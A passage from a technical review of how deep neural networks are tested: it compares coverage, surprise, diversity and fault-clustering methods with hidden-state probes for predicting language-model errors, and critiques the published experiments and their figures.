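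The coverage condition discards some of the failures, so the same search yields fewer images for training the detector. The experiments don't rule out that coverage could save some training time, if the filtered sets were much smaller and worked nearly as well. A fairer test would compare each filtered set with an equally large random sample of all the failures.

The large improvements also don't show that the failures themselves were valuable. Every retrained detector had seen new photographs, and mAP on clean images rose from 43 to about 55 per cent. Adding the same number of randomly chosen photographs might have achieved much of the improvement.

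### Why failing inputs can be poor training data

Some failures have causes other than gaps in the training data. The retraining experiments provide some evidence about which of these causes matter, but no experiment isolates one of them.

#### Skewed training data

Training only on failing inputs can teach a network the reverse of a rule that usually works. Suppose 95 per cent of malicious apps and only 5 per cent of harmless ones request a certain permission, and a network classifies apps by that permission alone. It fails on malicious apps that don't request the permission and on harmless ones that do. Among these failures, the permission perfectly predicts that an app is harmless, so a network trained on them alone would misclassify most ordinary apps.

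This could explain DSA's large losses on apps, since nearly everything it selected there was a failing input. If so, adding the old training data back should help, because the ordinary examples would outnumber the exceptions. But averaged over all the selection methods, accuracy on the 2018 and 2019 test sets fell by about 2.3 points with new data alone and 3.6 points with both. Zhang and colleagues don't report this comparison for DSA separately, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

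A selection can also be skewed without containing many failures. STD, which selects inputs with widely varying features, picked only about four failing apps out of 125 in each of these two settings, yet accuracy fell by about 14 points. Its average gain across all tasks rose from 0.89 to 4.76 points as the budget grew. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger selections of varied inputs represent the data better, which fits the idea that small ones can be skewed, but they didn't test this directly.

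#### Wrong labels and unusual inputs

Searching for failures also concentrates labelling mistakes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images have the wrong label and the network classifies 98 per cent of the images correctly, whether or not their labels are right. It will seem to fail on 98 of the mislabelled images, because its correct answers don't match their labels, and it will really fail on 198 of the others. A random sample contains 1 per cent wrong labels, but a sample of only apparent failures contains 33 per cent. Training on that sample would teach the network many of the mistakes.

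Unreadable digits and other very unusual inputs can also fill a selection without teaching the network much. Both effects are plausible reasons for DSA's poor results, but neither Weiss and Tonella nor Zhang and colleagues report how many selected inputs were mislabelled or unreadable.

#### Redundant selections

Weiss and Tonella's experiment provides more direct evidence that selections can be redundant. On Fashion-MNIST, ranking by additional NBC instead of total NBC turned a loss of 0.93 points into a gain of 0.71. Both rules use the same score, but only the additional rule avoids redundancy. NC showed a similar pattern on the two simpler image datasets, but SNAC did not. The additional rule also ranked failing images slightly earlier, so less redundancy may not be the only reason for the improvement.

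DSA probably selected redundant inputs on ordinary reviews, though not on apps. On the four review networks, it found about six times as many failing inputs as random selection. But when Zhang and colleagues grouped similar failures, DSA's failures formed about two groups on average, compared with about three for random selection. On the 2018 and 2019 apps, DSA's failures formed 16 or more groups, the most of any method, so redundancy can't explain its largest losses.

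Zhang and colleagues also retrained networks on failing inputs from one group at a time. They picked three groups per dataset, trained on 85 per cent of each group and kept the rest for testing. On digits, the retrained network correctly classified an average of 67 per cent of the remaining images from the same group, but only 21 per cent of the failing images from other groups. On reviews, the figures were 79 and 16 per cent. Failing inputs can therefore be very useful for correcting similar mistakes, but are much less useful for correcting those in other groups.

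## Studies that count distinct faults instead of failing inputs

A selection method can find many failures and still reveal few faults. Zhang and colleagues tried their methods on a set of digits, half of them adversarial. DSA selected 125 images on average, all of them failing inputs, but they formed only about seven groups of similar images. Random selection found about 61 failing images, which formed about eleven groups. A tester who wants to know how many different things are wrong with the network would therefore do better here picking at random, even though DSA finds more failures.

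Researchers estimate the number of faults in a network by grouping similar failing inputs, because a network has no faulty lines of code to count.

### From failing inputs to clusters

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity*, published in full in 2023, sets out a procedure for images in five steps:

1. Run the network on its training and test images and keep every image it gets wrong.
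2. Extract features. VGG-16, a separate network trained on ImageNet, turns each image into 512 numbers, which are the activations of one of its own deep layers. The researchers add two more numbers, for the correct class and the predicted class.
3. Reduce the dimensions. An algorithm called UMAP compresses these numbers into a shorter list while keeping similar images close together.
4. Cluster the images. HDBSCAN, another algorithm, looks for regions where images lie densely together. It treats isolated images as outliers, and the researchers discard them.
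5. Treat each cluster as one fault. A test suite reveals a fault if it contains at least one failing image from that cluster.

This produced 187 clusters for a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network that got about 17 per cent of its test images wrong. The number of clusters depends on the settings of the two algorithms. The team tried more than 500 combinations of settings for each network and kept the one that gave the tightest and best separated clusters. One of the two measures they used was the Silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares an input's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster.

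Zhang and colleagues adapted the procedure to other kinds of data and found that the results depended heavily on the choice of tools. They used the Silhouette score, which measures how neatly the failures fall into groups but not whether each group has its own cause. On film reviews, the score was 0.91 with features from the language model RoBERTa and 0.16 with features from BERT, a similar model. On Android apps, it fell from 0.83 to 0.06 when principal component analysis, an older and simpler method, replaced UMAP.

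### Checking the clusters by retraining

Both groups therefore tested whether fixing one cluster leaves the others broken. They retrained a network on most of one cluster, then tested it on the rest of that cluster and on the other clusters. Accuracy on these inputs was zero before retraining, because the original network got all of them wrong.

| Data | Accuracy on the same cluster | Accuracy on other clusters |
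|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 67% | 21% |
| Udacity road images (steering) | 87% | 19% |
| Android apps | 81% | 32% |
| IMDb reviews | 79% | 16% |

These are Zhang and colleagues' averages over three clusters per dataset. The 2023 study used the ten largest clusters for each of two CIFAR-10 networks and got similar results, with 67 and 69 per cent on the same cluster and 28 and 30 per cent on the others.

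The check does not fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that each cluster represents a unique fault. Training on some images usually helps most with similar images, whatever made the network fail on them. Failing digits grouped only by their correct class might therefore pass the same check. A comparison with such groups would show how much the clusters add.

The average for the other clusters can also hide two clusters with the same cause. Suppose a network has 20 clusters, and retraining on one of them corrects 95 per cent of the inputs in a second cluster and 17 per cent in each of the remaining 18. The second cluster almost certainly shares a cause with the first, but the average over the 19 other clusters is only 21 per cent, the same as the figure for digits. Some of that 21 per cent may also come from retraining itself, because accuracy on these inputs starts at zero and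 any change to the network can only raise it.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* describes the number of clusters as an approximation of the number of distinct faults and notes that discarding outliers leaves out rare faults.

### Geometric diversity

If many failures share a cause, a varied set of inputs should reveal more faults than a uniform one of the same size. The 2023 study tested this with scores that ignore the network under test and describe only the images. Its main score, geometric diversity (GD), is

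$$G(S) = \det\big(V_S V_S^{T}\big)$$

where $S$ is a set of images and each row of $V_S$ contains the VGG-16 features of one image, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that these rows span. Take two images with two features each. If their features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they span a square and GD is 1. If the second image has features (0.8, 0.6), it points in a direction closer to the first, and GD falls to 0.36. Two identical images have a GD of 0.

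GD is also zero when a set contains more images than there are features, so large sets need features from a layer with more neurons. The researchers take the logarithm of the determinant because its raw value can be too large for a computer to store.

The researchers compared GD with a simpler score, STD, which measures how much each feature varies across the set and combines the results. STD can mislead because two widely separated groups of near-identical images may score higher than a set in which every image is different. As they added classes to sets of 100 images, GD rose steadily, while STD rose less regularly.

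### Diversity and coverage on natural images

The main experiment used ordinary test images, with no adversarial or corrupted ones. It tested two networks each on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and one each on Fashion-MNIST and house numbers, for a total of six network-dataset pairings. For each pairing, the team drew 60 random sets of images at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 images. At each size, they correlated each score with the number of faults across the 60 sets, which gave 30 correlations per score.

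| Score | Significant positive correlations with faults, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric diversity | 30 |
| STD | 10 |
| KMNC | 5 |
| Top-k coverage | 4 |
| Likelihood-based surprise coverage | 3 |
| NC | 2 |
| NBC | 2 |
| SNAC | 2 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0 |

Of the 210 correlations tested between the seven coverage criteria and faults, 18 were significant and positive. Chance alone would produce about five, so coverage may be related to faults, but too weakly and inconsistently for a tester to use. Coverage also rarely correlated with GD, so more varied images did not reliably exercise more of the network.

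GD's record looks much better, but its correlations are modest, ranging from 0.25 to 0.39 on four of the six pairings. They are also surprisingly uniform. With only 60 sets per test, a true correlation of 0.3 should give results scattered between roughly 0.05 and 0.5, and about a third of them should miss significance, but none did. An independent replication would be valuable.

GD may also have had an advantage in this comparison because the team used VGG-16 features both to calculate diversity and to define the faults. A set spread widely across those features will tend to include images from more clusters, whether or not the clusters correspond to real faults. To check this, the researchers clustered all the test images, failing or not, for two of the pairings. Sets that covered more of these general clusters did not contain more faults. This partly eases the concern, but calculating GD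 with features from a different network would be a more direct test.

*Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* reports preliminary experiments that found no significant correlation between diversity and the number of failing inputs. The researchers suspected that redundant failures were hiding the effect. That explanation is more plausible for sets of 1,000 images, where many failures share a cluster, than for small sets, which contain few redundant failures. In the same group's next paper, *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024), which used the same six pairings, random sets of 100 images revealed between 10 and 14 faults. These networks fail on 12 to 17 of every 100 images, so nearly every failing image counted as a separate fault. At that size, a score that tracks faults should also track failures.

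### DeepGD

A diverse set of images may contain few failures, and the images the network is least certain about may all fail for the same reason, so DeepGD searches for sets that are high in both diversity and uncertainty. Its genetic algorithm starts with 700 random sets of a fixed size, combines the better ones, and replaces images that add little uncertainty or diversity. After 300 rounds, it picks the set that comes closest to having both the highest average DeepGini score and the highest GD.

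Aghababaeyan and colleagues measured the number of faults each method found as a percentage of the most it could have found with the same number of images. The table gives averages over the six pairings.

| Selection method | 100 images | 300 images | 500 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12 | 21 | 31 |
| NC, threshold 0.75 | 14 | 24 | 31 |
| LSA | 27 | 39 | 49 |
| DSA | 30 | 43 | 56 |
| DeepGini | 42 | 54 | 68 |
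| 1 minus top probability | 44 | 56 | 70 |
| DeepGD | 47 | 58 | 72 |

Output uncertainty accounts for most of DeepGD's success. Adding diversity to DeepGini gained four or five points, but selecting inputs by one minus the top probability came within about three points of DeepGD without any search. The comparison doesn't include selection by GD alone, so it doesn't measure how well diversity does by itself. DeepGD also searches for diversity in the same VGG-16 features that define the faults, which may explain part of its small lead.

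Retraining can test the selection methods without relying on the clusters. After retraining with 300 selected images, accuracy on altered copies of the test images rose by an average of 8.8 points with DeepGD and by 7.1 to 7.5 points with three uncertainty-based methods. The experiment had no random baseline, and the researchers had deliberately undertrained some of the networks to leave room for improvement. On one digit network, 300 images chosen by DeepGD raised accuracy on the original test set by 11.1 points, the same gain as adding all 10,000 test images. Much of that gain probably came from training the network for longer.

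### Cluster counts in the 2026 benchmark

The inputs that Zhang and colleagues selected with GD or STD covered no more clusters than randomly chosen inputs. The table shows their results averaged over the same four budgets as before, from 50 to 200 inputs.

| Selection method | Clusters, classification | Clusters, steering |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 10.2 | does not apply |
| DeepGini | 6.9 | does not apply |
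| Random | 2.7 | 7.5 |
| GD | 2.7 | 7.3 |
| STD | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| NC | 2.2 | 11.9 |
| KMNC | 2.1 | 9.4 |

NC leads on steering angles whether one counts clusters or failing inputs. DSA likewise leads in classification on both counts, though its lead is smaller and it is still unclear which labels it used. The diversity scores did poorly on corrupted digits, where GD found 2.75 clusters and STD found 2.0, while random selection found 4.75.

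Some of these counts are wrong. On one set of apps, random choice found an average of 0.25 failing inputs but 4.25 clusters, which is impossible. All 15 cluster counts for customer reviews are identical to those for corrupted film reviews, and one cluster count for steering is negative. Leaving out the two faulty classification settings changes each average in the table by at most 0.4, so the ranking of the diversity scores doesn't depend on them.

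#### Why the two studies disagree about diversity

The results conflict less than they seem to. The 2023 study correlated diversity with faults across random sets, while the 2026 study deliberately picked very diverse sets. With a correlation of 0.3, a set two standard deviations more diverse than average would be expected to have only about 0.6 standard deviations more faults. For sets of 100 images from the 2023 networks, that is about two more faults than the usual 12.

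Diversity helps even less when a network rarely fails. The digit networks in the 2023 study got 12 to 16 per cent of their test images wrong, but those in the 2026 study got only 1 to 5 per cent wrong. GD selected three to seven failing images from each ordinary digit test set, about as many as random choice did, and so few failures can't reveal many faults, however varied the selection is.

The 2026 counts also seem to exclude isolated failures. On one set of apps, STD selected four failing inputs on average, but these counted as zero clusters. In the 2023 study, a single failing image was enough to reveal a fault if it belonged to one of the clusters found beforehand. Excluding isolated failures puts diversity scores at a disadvantage, because the failures they select are more likely to be scattered.

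The adversarial digits are a better test because half of those images fail. On them, STD found 13.75 clusters, GD 11.75 and random choice 11.25. These results fit the idea that diversity helps when failures are plentiful, but they come from only one setting, and GD beat random choice by only half a cluster.

### Grouping known failures by neuron relevance

*Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) presents HUDD, a method developed with IEE, a supplier of in-car monitoring systems, to help engineers work out why a network makes mistakes. Coverage and surprise use a network's activations to guess which inputs will fail, whereas HUDD uses the network's inner neurons only after labels have shown which inputs failed.

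HUDD groups failing images by how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer. It starts with the output and works backwards through the layers, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it. In a simple layer, the relevance of neuron $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_{l} \frac{a_i\, w_{il}^{+}}{\sum_j a_j\, w_{jl}^{+}}\; R_l$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{il}^{+}$ is its weight to neuron $l$ in the next layer if that weight is positive and zero otherwise, and $R_l$ is the relevance of neuron $l$. Suppose two neurons feed a third whose relevance is 1. One has an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.5, and the other an activation of 0.6 and a weight of 1. Their contributions are 0.45 and 0.60, so their relevances are 0.43 and 0.57. The less active neuron matters more, a difference that neuron coverage can't detect because it ignores the weights to the next layer.

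The relevances of all the neurons in a layer form a heatmap. HUDD measures the distance between the heatmaps of every pair of failing images, merges similar images into clusters, and keeps the layer that gives the tightest clusters. Engineers then look at a few images from each cluster.

#### Whether the clusters make sense

Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to six networks, which identify gaze direction, whether an eye is open, head position, the location of facial features, traffic signs, and whether a person wears glasses. For five of them, the failing images formed between 14 and 20 clusters per network. The facial-feature network had 71 clusters because the team clustered the failures for each part of the face separately. For gaze direction, 5,371 failing images fell into 16 clusters, so an engineer who inspects five images per cluster looks at only 80.

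Four of the networks used simulated images, which allowed a more independent check. The simulator records the settings used to make each image, such as the angle of the head, and HUDD does not use them. In every cluster, at least one setting varied less than it did among all the failing images. Every cluster for gaze direction and head position had a setting whose variance was at least 50 per cent lower, as did 57 per cent of the clusters for open and closed eyes.

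Because there are many settings, one will often vary less within a cluster by chance, so the team also listed likely causes of failure in advance, such as a gaze angle close to the border between two classes. Thirteen of 15 gaze clusters, 15 of 17 head-position clusters, and 8 of 14 clusters for open and closed eyes matched a listed cause. (The paper gives the number of gaze clusters as 16 elsewhere.) One gaze cluster contained eyes looking straight ahead, a direction missing from the network's eight classes. Engineers would have to add a class to fix that fault, since retraining with the existing classes couldn't help.

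#### Choosing images for retraining

HUDD can also pick new images to label, choosing those whose heatmaps are closest to a cluster of known failures. It takes more images for larger clusters, then duplicates images from smaller clusters so that each cluster has equal weight in retraining. Fahmy and colleagues compared this with two baselines that used the same number of newly labelled images, chosen without HUDD. One baseline retrained the network only on the new images it got wrong, and the other on all of them. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

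| Network | Before | HUDD | Failing images only | All labelled images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95 | 96.23 | 95.77 | 95.80 |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03 | 94.41 | 91.65 | 92.33 |
| Head position | 44.07 | 68.13 | 66.73 | 66.30 |
| Facial features | 44.99 | 75.23 | 72.02 | 73.83 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65 | 93.03 | 92.63 | 92.73 |
| Glasses | 84.12 | 97.04 | 96.63 | 96.67 |

HUDD did best on all six networks, but most of the improvement came simply from having new labelled images. The paper's introduction highlights a gain of up to 30.24 points. That gain was on the facial-feature network, where the better baseline gained 28.84. On average, HUDD was one point ahead of the better baseline, and its largest lead was about two points, on the network for open and closed eyes.

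## Explanations for the gap between activations and errors

Unlike HUDD, coverage and surprise are computed without information about which inputs failed. Researchers have proposed several reasons why coverage in particular performs so poorly without this information, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### The correct label and the decision boundary

Suppose a classifier with two classes has two neurons in its last inner layer, with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$. It compares the classes by their logits, the numbers that go into softmax. If the logit of class 1 exceeds that of class 2 by $10(h_1-h_2)$, the probability of class 1 is

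$$p_1 = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(h_1-h_2)}}$$

The network predicts class 1 when $h_1$ is larger and class 2 when $h_2$ is larger, so the decision boundary is the line $h_1=h_2$. Here are three inputs, with a coverage threshold of 0.5:

| Input | $h_1$, $h_2$ | Neurons covered | Logit difference | Prediction | Top probability | DeepGini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9, 0.85 | 2 | 0.5 | class 1 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
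| Q | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 8 | class 1 | 0.9997 | 0.0007 |
| R | 0.3, 0.35 | 0 | −0.5 | class 2 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

P and R are equally close to the boundary, but total coverage ranks P first and R last because both of P's activations happen to be high. DeepGini ranks P and R together at the top.

Suppose Q actually belongs to class 2, so the network's confident prediction is wrong. Both scores miss this error because DeepGini ranks Q last and Q covers one neuron, as an ordinary member of class 1 would.

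The boundary can explain why coverage does worse than output uncertainty. Output uncertainty depends on the weights 10 and −10, which were learned from labelled examples, but the neuron coverage (NC) of this layer would be the same whatever those weights were. The missing label can't explain the difference, because neither score uses the correct label of the input.

In *NPC*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2022) object to structural coverage in general because its relationship to a network's decision logic is unknown. They used a backward relevance calculation, much like HUDD's, to find the neurons in each layer that contributed most to a prediction. They call these neurons the input's critical decision path. In a CIFAR-10 network, the path contained an average of 17.9 per cent of each layer's neurons. Setting those neurons to zero changed the prediction for every training image, while setting all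 the others to zero changed it for 0.1 per cent.

So a small part of the network determined each answer. But many of the other neurons were probably already inactive, in which case NC wouldn't have counted them either. The FAST experiments are better evidence that a neuron's activation is a poor guide to its influence.

*NCCR* (2025) says that an image's class largely determines which neurons it activates, and calls it unreasonable to raise NC blindly. In three networks that classify digits, images of the same digit produced very similar activations.

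### Thresholds and saturation

Kim, Feldt and Yoo objected in 2018 that coverage criteria are "fundamentally discretisations" of continuous activations. For example, in the two-neuron network, swapping P's activations to (0.85, 0.9) changes the prediction to class 2, but coverage stays the same because both neurons are still above 0.5.

Coverage testing divides the possible inputs into cells and assumes that inputs in the same cell behave alike, so that a few tests per cell are enough. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) argues that adversarial examples break this assumption because they occur throughout the space that the coverage criteria divide, so a covered cell can still contain failures.

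Coarse cells are also covered quickly. If a neuron has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold on each new input, expected coverage after $n$ inputs is $1-0.9^n$, which reaches 90 per cent after 22 inputs and 99 per cent after 44. After that, even a very informative failure can add at most about one percentage point. Coverage can saturate just as fast in real networks, as Feng and colleagues found when they ranked digits by additional coverage.

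Smaller cells postpone saturation, but Xie and colleagues point out that a very fine criterion requires a huge number of inputs, many of which trigger almost the same decision logic. Pavlitskaya and colleagues report a similar criticism that cells too large to single out adversarial inputs can still be too small for natural failures, which are rare.

The evidence is mixed on whether thresholds are the main problem. Weiss and Tonella ranked digits much better using raw distance-based surprise scores than using the same scores sorted into buckets, though part of the difference came from a ranking rule that rewards new buckets. But NLC, which uses no thresholds, still failed to distinguish errors from harmless noise in text.

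Thresholds also ensure that an extra test never lowers the score. In their 2026 critique, Kim and colleagues suggest that a continuous criterion could ensure this too, perhaps by measuring the volume that the activations fill, but they expect it to be harder to compute and to interpret as a percentage.

### Novelty without error, and error without novelty

Surprise adequacy keeps the continuous activation values, so the objection about thresholds doesn't apply to it. It assumes that networks make more errors on unfamiliar inputs. Even if that is true on average, a network can still get many unfamiliar inputs right and many familiar ones wrong.

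An unusual input does not always fail. If activations in the two-neuron network never exceeded 1 during training, an input at (3, 0.2) is far outside the training range, but it is also far on the class 1 side of the boundary and may well belong to class 1. The experiments with harmlessly altered images and texts produced many real cases like this. An input can also fail without being unusual, as Q shows.

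Language models make errors like Q's when they follow a strong but misleading association. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". Obama and Chicago often appear together in text, and the same association produces a correct answer when the model is asked where Obama studied.

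The team gave Llama-3-8B 12,293 incomplete factual sentences and sorted its wrong answers by how much they depended on the subject. To measure this, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model produces its answer, and recorded how much the output probabilities changed. A wrong answer counted as an "associated" error if this change was larger than the average for correct answers. There were 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 other errors.

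Detection methods based on the model's internal signals separated the other errors from correct answers with an AUROC of about 0.86 to 0.93, but associated errors with an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random wrong answer above a random correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

The sorting rule partly guarantees this result, because it selects associated errors for their resemblance to correct answers. But the rule didn't use activation strength, and the subject's activations were still about as strong for associated errors as for correct answers, and up to about 5 per cent weaker for the other errors.

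Familiarity still helped predict errors, since about 95 per cent of answers were wrong for the subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, compared with 48 per cent for the most viewed. Associated errors made up 16 per cent of all errors, but 29 per cent of errors about the most viewed subjects. A novelty score could therefore find most of this model's errors but miss many of those that users are likely to see.

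### Validation on adversarial examples

Another proposed explanation is that researchers came to trust coverage because of how they evaluated it. Kim and colleagues note that most studies have judged coverage criteria by their response to adversarial examples, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* makes the same criticism. Such studies overrate a criterion that responds to the alteration of an input rather than to the resulting error. Boundary coverage responded this way in the controls with harmless alterations.

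However, adversarial examples did not make every criterion look effective, and for some criteria they should have raised doubts. Xie and colleagues took 1,000 ordinary test images and replaced between 1 and 10 per cent of them with failing inputs. NC at a threshold of 0.5 and k-multisection coverage (KMNC) rose as they added natural failures. With adversarial failures, the two measures did not always rise, and KMNC fell on three of the networks. Yan and colleagues similarly found that Sign-Sign coverage fell as the share of adversarial images grew.

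The rise with natural failures is some evidence for NC, but the size of the rise is unclear because Xie and colleagues rescaled each criterion by the range of its own changes. An increase from 60.0 to 60.1 per cent could therefore look as large as one from 60 to 80. They also didn't include unusual images that the network classified correctly.

*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) disputes the earlier finding that coverage is unrelated to natural failures. It measures which combinations of input values a data set contains, reports a link with errors, and argues that this amounts to covering the network's input layer. However, input values describe the data before the network processes it, so their coverage could predict errors even if coverage of inner neurons did not.

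### Features spread over many neurons

The comparison between a neuron and a line of code assumes that each neuron does a separate job. Kim and colleagues doubt that networks have such discrete units at all. In the two-neuron network, let $s=h_1+h_2$ and $d=h_1-h_2$. The answer depends only on $d$, while $s$ might reflect something irrelevant, such as brightness. Each neuron mixes the two:

$$h_1=\frac{s+d}{2}, \qquad h_2=\frac{s-d}{2}$$

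Increasing brightness can push both neurons over the threshold without changing $d$. The feature that decides the class is a direction across both neurons, so counting neurons one at a time doesn't measure it.

Real networks differ in how widely they spread their features across neurons. When Xie and colleagues set only the most relevant fifth of each critical path to zero, 98 per cent of predictions changed on one CIFAR-10 network but only 9 per cent on another. Setting the whole path to zero changed every prediction on both. The first network depended on a few neurons, whereas the remaining neurons in the second could almost always produce the same answer.

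Large language models have many more neurons than independent patterns of activation. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) recorded 8,192 numbers per token from Llama 3.3 70B and found that these varied along the equivalent of fewer than 100 directions. Counting active neurons in such data therefore mostly counts the same few patterns repeatedly. The data consisted mainly of short true and false statements, and activations would probably vary along more directions if the text were more varied.

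### Predicting errors from hidden states

If coverage fails because it summarises activations badly, a better summary should recover the missing information. Many studies since 2025 have tested this on language models with a probe, a small classifier that uses a model's hidden state to predict whether its answer is wrong. A hidden state is the activation trace of one layer at one token. Most of these probes are linear: they multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. The weights can define a direction across thousands of neurons, but the probe needs answers labelled right or wrong to learn them.

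Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, recorded hidden states after six models had read a question but before they had begun to answer. They averaged the states for questions that a model went on to answer correctly, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The probe scores a new hidden state $h$ by its position along the line between the two averages:

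$$\text{score}(h)=\frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad w=\mu_{\text{true}}-\mu_{\text{false}}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint. The team trained the probe on trivia questions and tested it on five other kinds. They compared it with a classifier that had only the question's text and with the confidence that the model stated when asked. Averaging the published results over the six models gives these AUROCs:

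| Test questions | Hidden-state probe | Question text only | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, as in training | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

The hidden states had no advantage over the text on new trivia questions, but they did on most other kinds, so the probe must have found something more general than the topics a model is bad at. It worked well with as few as 160 labelled questions. But the study didn't compare the probe with the models' output probabilities, which is the comparison that matters most to a tester who already has them.

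#### Failure to transfer to mathematics

Despite the near-chance result on GSM8K, the hidden states may still contain information about mathematical errors. According to *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a failed linear probe shows only that this probe couldn't recover the answer with that prompt at that token. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), linear probes on two mathematics models reached AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.78 on GSM8K, compared with 0.58 and 0.54 for a classifier based on the words in the question.

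How well a probe detects errors also depends on where it reads the model's activations. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple sums detected errors in the steps of GSM8K solutions with up to 85 per cent accuracy. Those probes used hidden states from the calculation itself, when there was already a specific error to detect.

Probes for true and false statements also transfer unevenly. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of truth, such as definitions or facts about fictional worlds, worked well on the other kinds but had an AUROC of only about 0.55 on answers that a model had changed to please the user. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on all of them, so a common direction existed, but training on one kind was not enough to identify it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites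 earlier work in which probes trained on a single task also transferred poorly and training on more than 40 data sets helped.

#### What hidden states add to the output

A probe can reach a high AUROC by using information that is also available outside the activations. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe and 0.657 for prompt length on 444 programming tasks. The probe did more than detect long prompts, but prompt length is a weak baseline, and the test tasks came from the same benchmark as the training tasks.

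In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's errors from the hidden states of another model that had read the same question. These mostly did as well as probes trained on the first model's own states, because models tend to fail on the same questions. On questions that only one of the two models answered correctly, probes on the model's own states did about 5 per cent better for factual questions and no better for mathematics. Much of what probes detect therefore seems to be the question's difficulty rather than something specific to the network under test.

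In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured how much hidden states help detect errors when a tester already makes full use of the output. Their baseline combined the answer, its wording, the prompt, the output probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. They then added the hidden state and recorded the change in AUROC.

In one task, two models had to recall the identifiers of known security weaknesses. Hidden states alone detected invented identifiers with AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.91, but the baseline already reached 0.99 and 0.97, so adding hidden states to it gained only 0.002 and 0.004. On multiple-choice questions, the gains were larger, at 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama's gain fell to 0.039 when the baseline included its whole written response, which contained some of the same information as the hidden states.

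A model's final verdict can lose much more of the information in its hidden states. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), four "observer" models checked texts for claims that the texts' sources did not support. Linear probes on the observers' hidden states had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. The Qwen observers' stated verdicts reached only 0.66 to 0.73, and a Llama observer's verdict was worse than chance at 0.42. The probes learned from labelled examples, so not all of the gap reflects information lost on the way to the output.

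*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence of such a loss. On a task with about 50 possible answers, a probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74 per cent of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with about 2 per cent expected from guessing.

Activations therefore contain information about errors, but coverage discards it. Much of that information is also in the output, and probes use labels to extract the rest. These studies used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, mostly on questions with short answers, so the size of the gain may differ for today's leading models.

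### Adding labels or decision paths to neuron scores

Two methods from software testing tried to repair neuron-based scores without giving up on individual neurons. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019), in *DeepFault*, added labels. They borrowed fault localisation, a technique that looks for lines of code that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones, and applied it to neurons. One of their three formulas, Tarantula, is

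$$\text{suspiciousness}(n)=\frac{f_n}{f_n+g_n}$$

where $f_n$ is the share of failing inputs that activate neuron $n$ and $g_n$ the share of passing inputs that do. A neuron active on 60 per cent of failing inputs and 10 per cent of passing ones scores 0.86. One that is active on every input scores 0.5. NC counts both simply as covered.

Eniser and colleagues tested the scores by slightly altering correctly classified images to raise the activations of the most suspicious neurons. Three networks that classify digits got 13 to 23 per cent of the altered images right when the alterations targeted ten neurons chosen with Ochiai, another of the formulas, and 75 to 87 per cent when they targeted ten neurons chosen at random. The random neurons came from similar layers, so depth doesn't explain the difference.

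Results on CIFAR-10 were less consistent. The third formula, D*, did no better than choosing neurons at random, and on one network Ochiai lowered accuracy to only 88 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for random neurons.

The digit results are good evidence that labels can identify neurons with a harmful influence. But Eniser and colleagues used only images they had altered for the test, so the results don't show that high activations in those neurons indicate which inputs a network will fail on in ordinary use. The researchers also concede that identifying a single defective neuron has limited value, since the output combines the effects of many neurons.

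Neuron path coverage, which Xie and colleagues built from critical decision paths, needs no correct labels for the test inputs. It groups the paths of the training images within each predicted class, then compares a new input's path with the typical paths of the class the network predicts for it. In each layer, the similarity is the number of neurons the two paths share divided by the number that appear in either. The criterion sorts these similarities into buckets and counts the buckets a test suite reaches.

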